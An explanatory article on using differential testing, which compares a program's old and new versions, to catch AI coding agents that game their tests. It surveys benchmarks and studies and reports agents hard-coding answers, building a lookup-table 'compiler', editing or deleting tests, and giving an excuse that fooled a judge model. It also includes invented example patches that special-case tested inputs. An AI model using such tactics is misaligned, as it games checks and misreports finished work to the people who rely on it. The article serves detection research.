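# Comparing a program's old and new behaviour to check AI coding agents that can game their tests

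## Tests, test gaming and the old program as a reference

Differential testing checks software by running two programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. If the two are versions of one program from before and after a change, any difference in their behaviour points to something the change altered. Compiler engineers were using this method in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools to read and edit a project's source code and run commands, often with little supervision.

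Coding agents now produce a lot of code. Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of these agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub at the start of December and found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model writes about 90% of the code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). An automated test suite is usually the first check on all this code.

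### Tests and oracles

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test for a function that sorts lists might pass in 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3 back. A test suite is a project's collection of tests. Regression testing means rerunning the suite after each change to catch regressions, which are cases where something that used to work has stopped working.

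Choosing a test's input is easier than deciding what the right output is. Testers call whatever decides this the oracle. In the sorting example, the oracle is the programmer who worked out 1, 2, 3 by hand. This is easy for a list of three numbers but very laborious for a compiler or a physics simulation. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways to automate this judgment and note that without automation, a human has to decide whether each observed behaviour is correct. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called evaluating the result the "ugliest problem in testing".

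### How a benchmark judges an agent's patch

The usual way of scoring a coding agent comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real repairs. They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests on the code without the repair and then with it, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. For each one, an agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a patch (a set of line edits).

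Two groups of tests then decide the outcome. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the human-written fix, so they check for the work the issue requested. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they catch regressions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a patch resolves the issue only if both groups pass. Both groups are held-out tests, meaning that the agent doesn't see them. In an ordinary project, an agent can usually read and run the project's own suite, so those tests are called visible tests.

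The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened, was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it, partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training and partly because of problems with the tests. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

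So a failing test does not always mean a bad patch. For anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's work, though, a bad patch that passes the tests is more worrying.

### What a passing suite leaves unchecked

"Testing is always incomplete," McKeeman wrote. Even a function that takes just two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to finish. Real test suites check only a handful of possible inputs. The projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, but the median task has only 51 tests to check that a patch hasn't changed existing behaviour.

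Even a project's existing tests may not all run. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix modified, although a patch can easily affect code that other test files cover. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that even a test that executes a changed statement may not check the behaviour the statement affects.

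Researchers therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests used to judge it, and "correct" only if it does what people wanted on all the inputs the program is meant to handle. Many plausible but wrong patches are honest mistakes, where the agent misunderstood the problem and no test exposed the misunderstanding. Others come from test gaming, where the agent gets the tests to pass by some means other than doing the requested work. Test gaming is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose.

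An invented patch to a real task shows how little it takes. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and one SWE-bench issue reports that its function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The human fix came with one new line of testing, and that line checks exactly this text and nothing else. An agent could pass it as follows:

```python
def kernS(s):
    if s == "(2*x)/(x-1)":
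        x = Symbol("x")
        return 2*x/(x - 1)
    ...  # the faulty code, unchanged
```

The fault is still there, and any other formula that triggers it will crash the function. Yet the fail-to-pass check succeeds. The pass-to-pass tests almost inevitably succeed too, because they all passed on the old code, which still runs on every input but one.

Hiding the test would not have helped in this case, because the issue itself quotes the same formula as its example. Nor did human review treat the narrow check as a defect. The developers who screened this task for OpenAI gave its tests the best possible rating. Their main question about the tests was whether they would reject a valid solution, and these would not. (Reviewers could flag easily gamed tests in a free-form comment.)

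Testers ordinarily check a few values and assume that the program treats similar values in a similar way. This assumption is reasonable when the author was trying to solve the problem, but it fails in the example. If the author was trying to pass the test, the tested values may be the only ones that work. Testers could check many more inputs, but each one needs an expected output, so the oracle problem remains.

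### Where differential testing came from

A second program can stand in for the missing oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed this approach for programs whose right answers nobody can work out in advance. She called the second program a pseudo-oracle. It is written independently to the same specification, and the tester runs both programs on the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Agreement gives the tester some confidence but no proof, since both programs could contain the same mistake.

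McKeeman gave the method its present name in 1998, drawing on his experience testing compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run, and several companies had built compilers for the same language, C. His team wrote a generator that produced random C programs, fed each one to several compilers and kept the cases in which a compiler under test crashed, ran forever or gave a different result from the others. McKeeman described this as using computer time in place of the human effort of designing and evaluating tests. It found faults that a person might never think to look for, such as a compiler that could not handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

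He also ran into false alarms, a standing problem with the method. The C standard leaves some choices open, so two compilers can differ and both be right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe a program generator, Csmith, most of whose complexity goes into avoiding false alarms. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith writes random programs whose meaning depends on none of them. If two compilers then disagree, one of them has a bug, and with three or more the tester can take a vote on which result is right. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In one, a version of the widely used compiler GCC compiled a five-line function incorrectly, so that it reported 1 as greater than 255. These compilers were mature and had their own test suites,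 and Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites were inadequate for quality control.

All of that work compared independent programs. Other research compares two versions of the same program. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) framed this as a search for a witness input, which is an input on which two related programs give different outputs. It noted that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether such an input exists. Any practical tool therefore has to search with rules of thumb and will sometimes miss a difference.

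Evans and Savoia (2007), in *Differential testing*, built such a search out of automatic test generators. Their technique generates one test suite from the original program and another from the modified program, then compares the two versions' results on both suites. The second suite is useful because tests generated from the old version may never reach code that the change added. In a preliminary study of three programs, the technique found 21%, 34% and 21% more behaviour changes than regression testing alone, without anyone having to write expected outputs. The sample is small, and the figures include changes the programmers intended. The practice also spread to industry. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes engineers at Google running two versions of a program on the same input.

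*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) defines "different" precisely enough for a machine to apply. Two versions of a program diverge on a test if only one ends in an error, if both end in errors of different types, or if neither ends in an error and their outputs differ. It removes incidental details such as timestamps before comparing the versions. It also reruns every test on both versions and discards any whose result changes between runs, because a program that behaves randomly can give different results even when its code hasn't changed.

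### Which program to compare with

Checking an agent's patch this way requires a reference program to compare the new code's behaviour with. The classic choice is an independent implementation, which exists where several parties have built the same thing to a common standard, as with C compilers, or where a team is replacing old software with a new program that must behave identically. Most code has no independent implementation. A team could ask a second agent to write one, but that agent may misread the task in the same way as the first. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about tests that come from the same model as the patch.

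A human-written fix is the natural reference in a benchmark like SWE-bench, where every task comes from an issue that somebody has already resolved. The fix shows what at least one competent person considered finished work. But a valid patch can differ from it on points the issue left open, so a person still has to judge any difference. Outside benchmarks, such a fix is rarely available, because people usually ask an agent to write a fix that doesn't exist yet.

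When an agent changes an existing project, the old version of the program is normally the only one of these references available, and it takes no extra work to obtain. But it is an imperfect guide to correct behaviour, because it contains the fault the agent was supposed to repair or lacks the feature the agent was supposed to add. A good patch therefore has to behave differently from it in some cases.

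Another SymPy task involved the library's check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. According to the issue, the check also rejected ordinary points when automatic simplification was off. Wang and colleagues examined a patch from an agent called CodeStory that passed the benchmark's tests by skipping the check whenever simplification is off. The human fix corrected the check. Their tool PatchDiff uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. Its test for this task tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The human-written version raised the proper error, and the agent's version accepted the invalid point.

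Comparison with the old version would have exposed this patch too, since the old version raised the error on imaginary points and the agent's version does not. But the old version also raised the error on ordinary points, and the agent's task was to stop that. In both cases the comparison shows only that an error has disappeared, so only someone who has read the issue can tell that the change on imaginary points is a regression and the change on ordinary points is intended.

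The invented `kernS` patch would be much harder to catch by comparing it with the old version than with the human-written fix. The patched and old versions differ only on the input in the issue, and that difference is exactly what the issue requested. They behave the same on every other formula, including the ones that crash. A comparison with the human-written fix would expose the patch on the next formula that triggers the fault. With only the old version to compare against, a reviewer would have to notice that differences that should be there are missing.

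## How often coding agents game their tests

Patches that pass their tests without repairing anything predate language models. Researchers first found them in automated program repair, which builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer. Later experiments looked for the same problem in coding agents, and their estimates range from under 1% of attempts to more than three quarters, mostly because the experiments set very different tasks and define gaming differently.

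### Repair tools that deleted features

GenProg, a repair tool from the early 2010s, started with a faulty C program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It made variants of the program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the code, and tested each one until a variant passed every test. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 bugs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, and found flaws in the test harness. Some tests checked only that the patched program ended with an exit code of 0, which usually signals success, and ignored its output. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the bugs were in the interpreter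 that runs PHP programs, and Wu and colleagues note that the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests.

That left 18 bugs with a plausible patch, and GenProg had a correct patch for only two of them. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some of the plausible patches removed features people wanted, and some introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could do nothing except remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, which was at least as good as any of the three tools they had studied. (A deletion is sometimes the right repair. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), all the correct patches from the three tools were deletions too.)

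When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again, GenProg produced no patches, possibly because no correct repair was among the edits it could make.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem with two test suites per program. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs from an introductory programming course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to reach every branch of a model solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and judged its patch with the other. Patches often broke behaviour that the tool's suite barely tested, and the problem was worse when that suite covered less of the program. The repair tool RSRepair often made a program worse if the program already passed most of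 its tests.

The students' own fixes had the same weakness, although the students never saw the tests and learned only how many they had passed. The model solutions were 13 to 24 lines long, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in real projects. It does suggest that bad patches can pass tests without anyone intending to cheat. GenProg and RSRepair produced such patches by trying edits more or less at random and keeping whatever passed an incomplete test suite.

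### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied the two-suite design to coding agents and far larger programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features without adding new requirements. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test runs a query that does both. The measure is a subtraction:

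gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent that ran several other models. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the strategy for generating and keeping candidate programs. Larger programs had larger gaps, with a worst case of 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, but code size is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21).

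The most blatant case came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured the version with the best visible score, so it selected the table.

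Zhao and colleagues use the whole gap as their measure of reward hacking, which seems too broad. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece of code that didn't work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns added by a join. An honest programmer working at the limit of their ability could leave the same gap. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which fits this explanation. The gap is a good measure of how far a passing suite overstates the finished work, but a poor estimate of how often agents cheat.

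Showing the agent tests that combine features does not reliably narrow the gap. It cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks.

Close human supervision did not eliminate the gap between visible and held-out test scores either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision. The compiler passes an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On the SpecBench compiler task, the compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The established suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so passing it did not require the model to handle invalid ones.

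### Held-out tests from the same pool

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found held-out tests much less useful in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each problem came in a folder with test cases and the script that runs them, both of which the agent could edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. They compared three ways of spotting gaming: failures on the held-out cases, edits to the test files, and a language model that read the problem and the submitted code. A person reviewed the submissions these checks flagged.

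Outright gaming was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers on one of them and Claude Code on three. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, altered the test script once, although its solution to that problem was correct. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4, also submitted what the study calls heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems. Such a program might solve small cases properly but return a fixed guess for large ones. Most of these heuristic solutions failed the visible tests. By the study's counts, about 70 of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests, and seven of those were hard-coded or heuristic.

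Across all 154 problems and the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and then failed a held-out one. Ten of these were hard-coded or heuristic; the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Another three heuristic solutions passed every held-out test, probably because the held-out cases were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut that worked on one set could easily work on the other. SpecBench's held-out tests differ in kind from its visible tests, which probably explains part of the much larger effect there.

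Checking for edited files mostly produced false alarms. Gemini CLI deleted the test script several times, but only after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up. The model judges did best. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no case that the reviewers knew of. But the reviewers had only 12 confirmed cases to test the judges on, and they only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged.

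### When no honest solution can pass

The other nine problems in Gabor and colleagues' set had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several valid answers, and others broke the problem's rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The sample is tiny, but a larger experiment also found frequent gaming when the tests were wrong.

In 2025 Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks, using a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. One version changes a single expected value to a wrong one, and the other requires two incompatible results. Before using the altered SWE-bench tests, the researchers checked that both the original human fix and an empty patch failed them. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain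 if a test is flawed. Any pass therefore counts as gaming, without anyone having to judge the agent's motives or the quality of its code.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests had one wrong value. The other models also gamed SWE-bench's large multi-file projects more often than the short contest problems.

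Small changes to the set-up had a large effect on these rates. On contest problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop at a flawed test instead of working around it. The same kind of instruction had less effect on SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. When the researchers also let GPT-5 hand the task to a human, its rate on those tasks dropped to 9%. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero for all models, but it also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks.

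These figures come from tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often agents game tests on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues add that a user would arguably want the agent to fix a wrong test, even if the instructions forbid it. Still, agents do encounter flawed tests. OpenAI's reviewers found some even in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had been screened.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. This is compatible with stronger models having smaller gaps on SpecBench, because much of that gap comes from a lack of skill, whereas an agent needs some skill to get past a contradictory test.

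Model judges also did worse on the larger tasks. Two Claude models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, from the web framework Django, the task was to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the code to prefer one of them. The agent first wrote the correct version. After the test failed, it reversed the order of preference and explained this as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation.

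*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports a similar result on TRACE, a dataset of 517 coding-session transcripts that a language model wrote and software engineers checked. About half of the transcripts include reward hacking. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. So the judges in EvilGenie were probably near-perfect in large part because the programs were short and the problems were clearly stated.

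### Ordinary tasks and training runs

Published rates are lower for tasks that an agent can solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues cite a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5 (2.3%). They also discuss the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its new models. On coding tasks that Anthropic chose because they invite gaming, Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time and set off an automated classifier 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders cannot check these numbers, because Anthropic has released neither the tasks nor much detail about the classifier. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

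A falling rate of gaming on a fixed set of tasks may not mean that models have become more honest. Gabor and colleagues found less gaming among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but they warn that it may have moved to harder problems, since a model has little reason to game a test it can pass without cheating.

Coding agents can game tests much more often when their training rewards passing them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes a coding model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, in this case passing the test suite. After training, the model passed 77.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A monitor flagged it in more than half of those passes for looking up the answer, for instance by searching for the original pull request. The monitor considered the pass clean on only 36.5% of the tasks.

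The team also ran the training with a penalty for whatever the monitor flagged. Flagged passes fell from 41.4% of all tasks to 0.7%, and clean passes rose to 65.0%. The same monitor determined both the penalty and these results, so any pass that used a shortcut it missed would count as clean. The team tried to limit this problem by reviewing new transcripts throughout training and adding the shortcuts it found.

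Looking up the answer is hard to classify as test gaming. An agent that copies the human fix submits a patch that probably works, and comparing the patched program's behaviour with a correct program's would reveal nothing wrong. But the benchmark score then doesn't measure the agent's skill, and the agent would have nothing to copy in a project where nobody has written the fix yet.

### Kinds of gaming

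TRACE lists 54 gaming techniques, and the Qwen team counted seven types of suspicious behaviour in its model's training attempts. Both lists include items that have little to do with wrong program behaviour, such as padding code with comments. The techniques that leave the program itself faulty mostly fit into four kinds.

| Kind of gaming | Examples from the list of 54 | Share of Qwen's training attempts |
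|---|---|---|
| Altered tests | Deleting a failing test, weakening what it checks, extending its time limit | 3.7% changed tests or expected results; 8.3% changed the harness or its settings |
| Special-cased inputs | Recognising a tested input and returning a stored answer | 30.0% fitted code to the visible tests |
| Partial implementations | Writing only the paths that tests run, leaving out untested edge cases and error handling | Not counted separately |
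| Damage outside the tested area | Removing branches that no test runs | Not counted separately |

The percentages in the table are based on broad definitions. In one of *The Verification Horizon*'s examples of test tampering, the agent only added a new test file to reproduce a bug. None of the behaviours in the table was associated with a higher pass rate. Attempts that fitted code to the visible tests passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Perhaps the model used these methods mainly when it was already stuck.

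How an agent games its tests depends partly on the model. On *ImpossibleBench*'s SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of the passes they got by gaming. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that gives different answers to the same input depending on how many times a test has called it. Making the test files read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1 and did not block the other methods.

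Partial implementations, such as SpecBench's disconnected database features and EvilGenie's heuristic solutions, are the hardest kind of test gaming to tell apart from honest failure. The agent did some of the requested work, and the code alone rarely shows whether the agent stopped because the tests passed or because it could do no better. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept the patch, since the program fails on the same inputs either way.

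Comparing a program's old and new behaviour is best suited to catching damage outside the tested area, but these experiments on coding agents measure that kind of damage least. In SpecBench and EvilGenie, the agent starts from little more than an empty template, so there is no working behaviour to break. ImpossibleBench uses existing projects but records only whether the altered tests pass. The clearest counts of this damage are still from 2015, when repair tools were deleting features to make a test pass.

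## What agreement between two versions can establish

Comparing the old and new programs can reveal that an agent deleted a working feature to make a test pass. The comparison is much less useful when the agent leaves the original fault in place, because the old program has the same fault. So what a matching result means depends on whether the program's behaviour should have changed on that input.

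### Inputs that should change and inputs that should not

Let P be the old program and P' the new one. For an input x, let O(P, x) be everything the tester observes when P runs on x: the output, any error, and side effects such as files P writes. The versions agree on x if O(P, x) = O(P', x) and diverge otherwise.

The task splits the valid inputs into a set K ("keep"), on which the program's behaviour must stay the same, and a set C ("change"), on which it must change.

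| | Versions agree | Versions diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Input in K | Old behaviour preserved | Regression |
| Input in C | Missing fix | Behaviour changed, perhaps wrongly |

The evidence is weakest in the last cell, because the old program shows what the output should no longer be but not what should replace it, so a changed output can still be wrong. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes issued after release for major operating systems were incorrect.

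Suppose a post office charges $2 for parcels of 1 to 500 grams and $4 for parcels of 501 to 1,000 grams, always in whole grams. It raises the higher price to $5 and asks an agent to update the program. K is then the weights from 1 to 500, and C is the weights from 501 to 1,000. The tests require a price of $5 at 600, 750 and 900 grams, and $2 at 100 and 400 grams. This patch passes them all:

```python
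def postage(grams):
    if grams in (600, 750, 900):
        return 5
    return 2 if grams <= 500 else 4
```

The versions agree on all 500 weights in K, so the patch passes a check for regressions. But 497 of the 500 weights in C still have the old price. Testing one random weight from C would expose the problem with a probability of 99.4%, provided the tester knew that its price should have changed. Without that knowledge, the tester couldn't distinguish the result at 620 grams from the result at 120 grams, because the two versions agree at both weights.

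The tester may not need a full list of correct prices. Lahiri (2015), in *Differential and cross-version program verification*, describes specifications that relate the results of two versions by some rule other than equality. In one of his examples, a total in the second version need only be at least as large as in the first. For the post office, the rule could be "above 500 grams, the new price is the old price plus $1". The old program then serves as an oracle on C as well as on K, and the patch above fails at 497 weights. But few real tasks change behaviour by such a simple rule.

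For security repairs, the old program's crashes roughly identify the inputs on which behaviour should change. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) treats the inputs that crash the old program as the ones that must change, and requires the patch to preserve behaviour on all others. In one example, from the smart-card software OpenSC, the old code converted a name to a number and used it as an array index without checking that it was in bounds. An incorrect patch reversed a condition and rejected every name that the program could convert. The patch stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but any valid name is a witness input, because the old version creates a file for it and the patched version refuses.

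### How the split applies to test gaming

An agent that deletes a failing test and leaves the program alone gets a perfect result from a regression check, as an empty patch would. The two versions of the program are identical, so they agree on all of K, but they also agree on all of C, where the fix is missing.

Special-casing the tested inputs produces almost the same result, except that the two versions differ on those inputs, which looks like evidence of a fix. Code that changes its answer from one call to the next, as some of the ImpossibleBench code did, is harder to catch, because a harness that calls each function once, in a fresh process, would record only the first answer. So for a program that keeps information between calls, x has to be a whole sequence of calls.

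A partial implementation changes behaviour on only part of C. Suppose a database used to reject a certain type of query, and the new version supports only the simplest examples. If the harder queries still produce the old error, a tester who knows the task can recognise the missing work. If they produce a wrong answer instead, the versions differ, as they should, and the comparison doesn't show that the answer is wrong. When an agent starts from an empty template, as in SpecBench, K is empty and the old version doesn't help.

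Damage outside the tested area is easier to catch because every broken input in K is a witness input, and broad damage produces many of them. The bad OpenSC patch, for example, broke every valid name. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any of these inputs, only that the task gave no reason to change the program's existing output.

### How much a random sample can show

K is usually far too large to run in full. Suppose a patch breaks a share p of the inputs in K, and the tester draws n inputs independently at random. Each draw misses the broken inputs with probability 1 − p, so all n miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one divergence is therefore

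1 − (1 − p)^n

If the postage patch also charges the wrong price for the 50 weights in K that end in 7, then p is 50/500, or 0.1. Testing 20 random weights from K would detect the error with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The project's own tests at 100 and 400 grams would never detect it.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when the versions have agreed on every input tested. If p were large, n agreements in a row would be unlikely. The chance of this is 5% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n agreements, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the versions diverge on less than 3/n of K. This limit is 15% after 20 inputs and 0.15% after 2,000.

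A limit of 0.15% still allows rare faults. If a patch goes wrong on one input in a million, 2,000 random inputs have about a 0.2% chance of including one that triggers the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million inputs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues apply the same formula to ordinary tests and find that a program that fails on one input in 10,000 still has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

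Real code changes can be even narrower than that. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, calculated which inputs 90 security patches affected in Linux, the emulator QEMU and the video software FFmpeg. One Linux patch changed the program's behaviour for 56 of the 2^32 possible values of a variable, those from 8 to 63. A tester would need about 230 million random values for a 95% chance of hitting one of them. An FFmpeg patch affected a single value, zero. These changes were intentional, but an accidental one could be just as narrow. Zero is among the first values an experienced tester would try, so a few well-chosen inputs can reveal a change that millions of random ones miss.

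A large share of diverging inputs doesn't prove that a patch is bad either. Sarker and colleagues compared sound repairs with crude ones that hard-coded a safe value or rejected too much. GPT-4o wrote most of the crude repairs for the experiment. On average, the crude repairs changed behaviour on 96.65% of inputs and the sound ones on 29.03%. Yet more than a third of the real patches changed behaviour on over 90% of inputs. One Linux patch affected 87.5% of the possible values of a variable that counts rectangles, because any count above 536,870,911 could lead to an out-of-bounds memory access. Ordinary software would hardly ever use half a billion rectangles, so a patch that changes behaviour on most possible inputs may affect almost none of the inputs that people use. The 3/n limit has the same weakness because it describes inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and users may supply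 very different ones.

It also assumes that whoever wrote the code did not know the inputs. The postage patch is wrong on 99.4% of C, so it would pass three tests at random weights from C about once in 4.6 million attempts. It was certain to pass the actual tests at 600, 750 and 900 grams because the agent wrote it for those three weights. Amrollahi and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A differential test has the same problem if the agent learns which inputs produced different outputs and writes special cases for them.

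Drawing fresh inputs for each patch solves that problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a bad patch passes. Suppose an agent submits 20 patches, each of which breaks a different random tenth of K, and the tester checks each one with 20 fresh inputs. The chance that at least one patch passes is 93%. With 200 inputs per patch, the chance falls to about one in 70 million.

### Why no tool can settle every case

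Sampling leaves some doubt about whether two versions behave the same unless the tester can run every input. Analysing the code instead cannot always settle the question, because equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs.

No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs. Let Q be any program, and let P return 0 for every whole number n. Let P' run Q for n steps, then return 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Both P and P' always finish, and they agree on every input exactly when Q never stops. A tool that could determine equivalence for all programs could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

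Real computers have finite memory, which removes the problem in principle, but the number of cases is usually far too large for this to help. It is more useful to let the tool return "unknown" for some programs. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a proof only has to work for the program in question, and that a computer can check it without a method that works for all programs.

### Proofs for particular pairs of programs

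Proving a program correct normally requires a formal specification, which programmers rarely write. *Regression Verification* (Strichman and Godlin) proposed using the program's previous version instead of a specification, and accepting that a tool would fail to prove some pairs equivalent. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) shows the basic construction, in which a small program passes the same arbitrary input to both versions and asserts that their outputs are equal. An existing verification tool then tries to prove that the assertion holds for every input.

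The proof uses the similarities between the two versions. The tool, RVT, starts with functions that call no others and works upwards. Once it has proved that the old and new versions of a function agree, it replaces both with the same placeholder. It assumes only that the placeholder gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so it doesn't have to analyse the function's code again. For a function that calls itself, RVT uses induction, assuming that the inner calls agree and checking that the two function bodies then agree. It rewrites loops as functions that call themselves and handles them the same way.

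*Regression verification* gives three reasons why proving that two versions agree can be easier in practice than proving a program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem breaks naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases the assumption that the induction needs is available automatically. But the induction depends on the two versions making matching calls. If one version adds up an array from the front and the other from the back, Sayedoff and Strichman's method cannot match their calls, even though the totals are the same.

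A proof of equality is most useful for a change that should not affect behaviour, such as tidying the code or making it faster, where C is empty. When a patch should change something, the proof is bound to fail, and a description of the differences is more useful. *Differential symbolic execution* (Person, Dwyer and colleagues, 2008) introduced a way to produce one. As Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023) explain in *PASDA*, the method runs each version on symbols instead of numbers and follows every branch it can reach. Each path gives a condition on the input and a formula for the output. For the old postage function, with w for the weight, the two paths are "w ≤ 500 gives 2" and "w > 500 gives 4". The method then compares the two versions' lists of paths to find the conditions under which their outputs differ.

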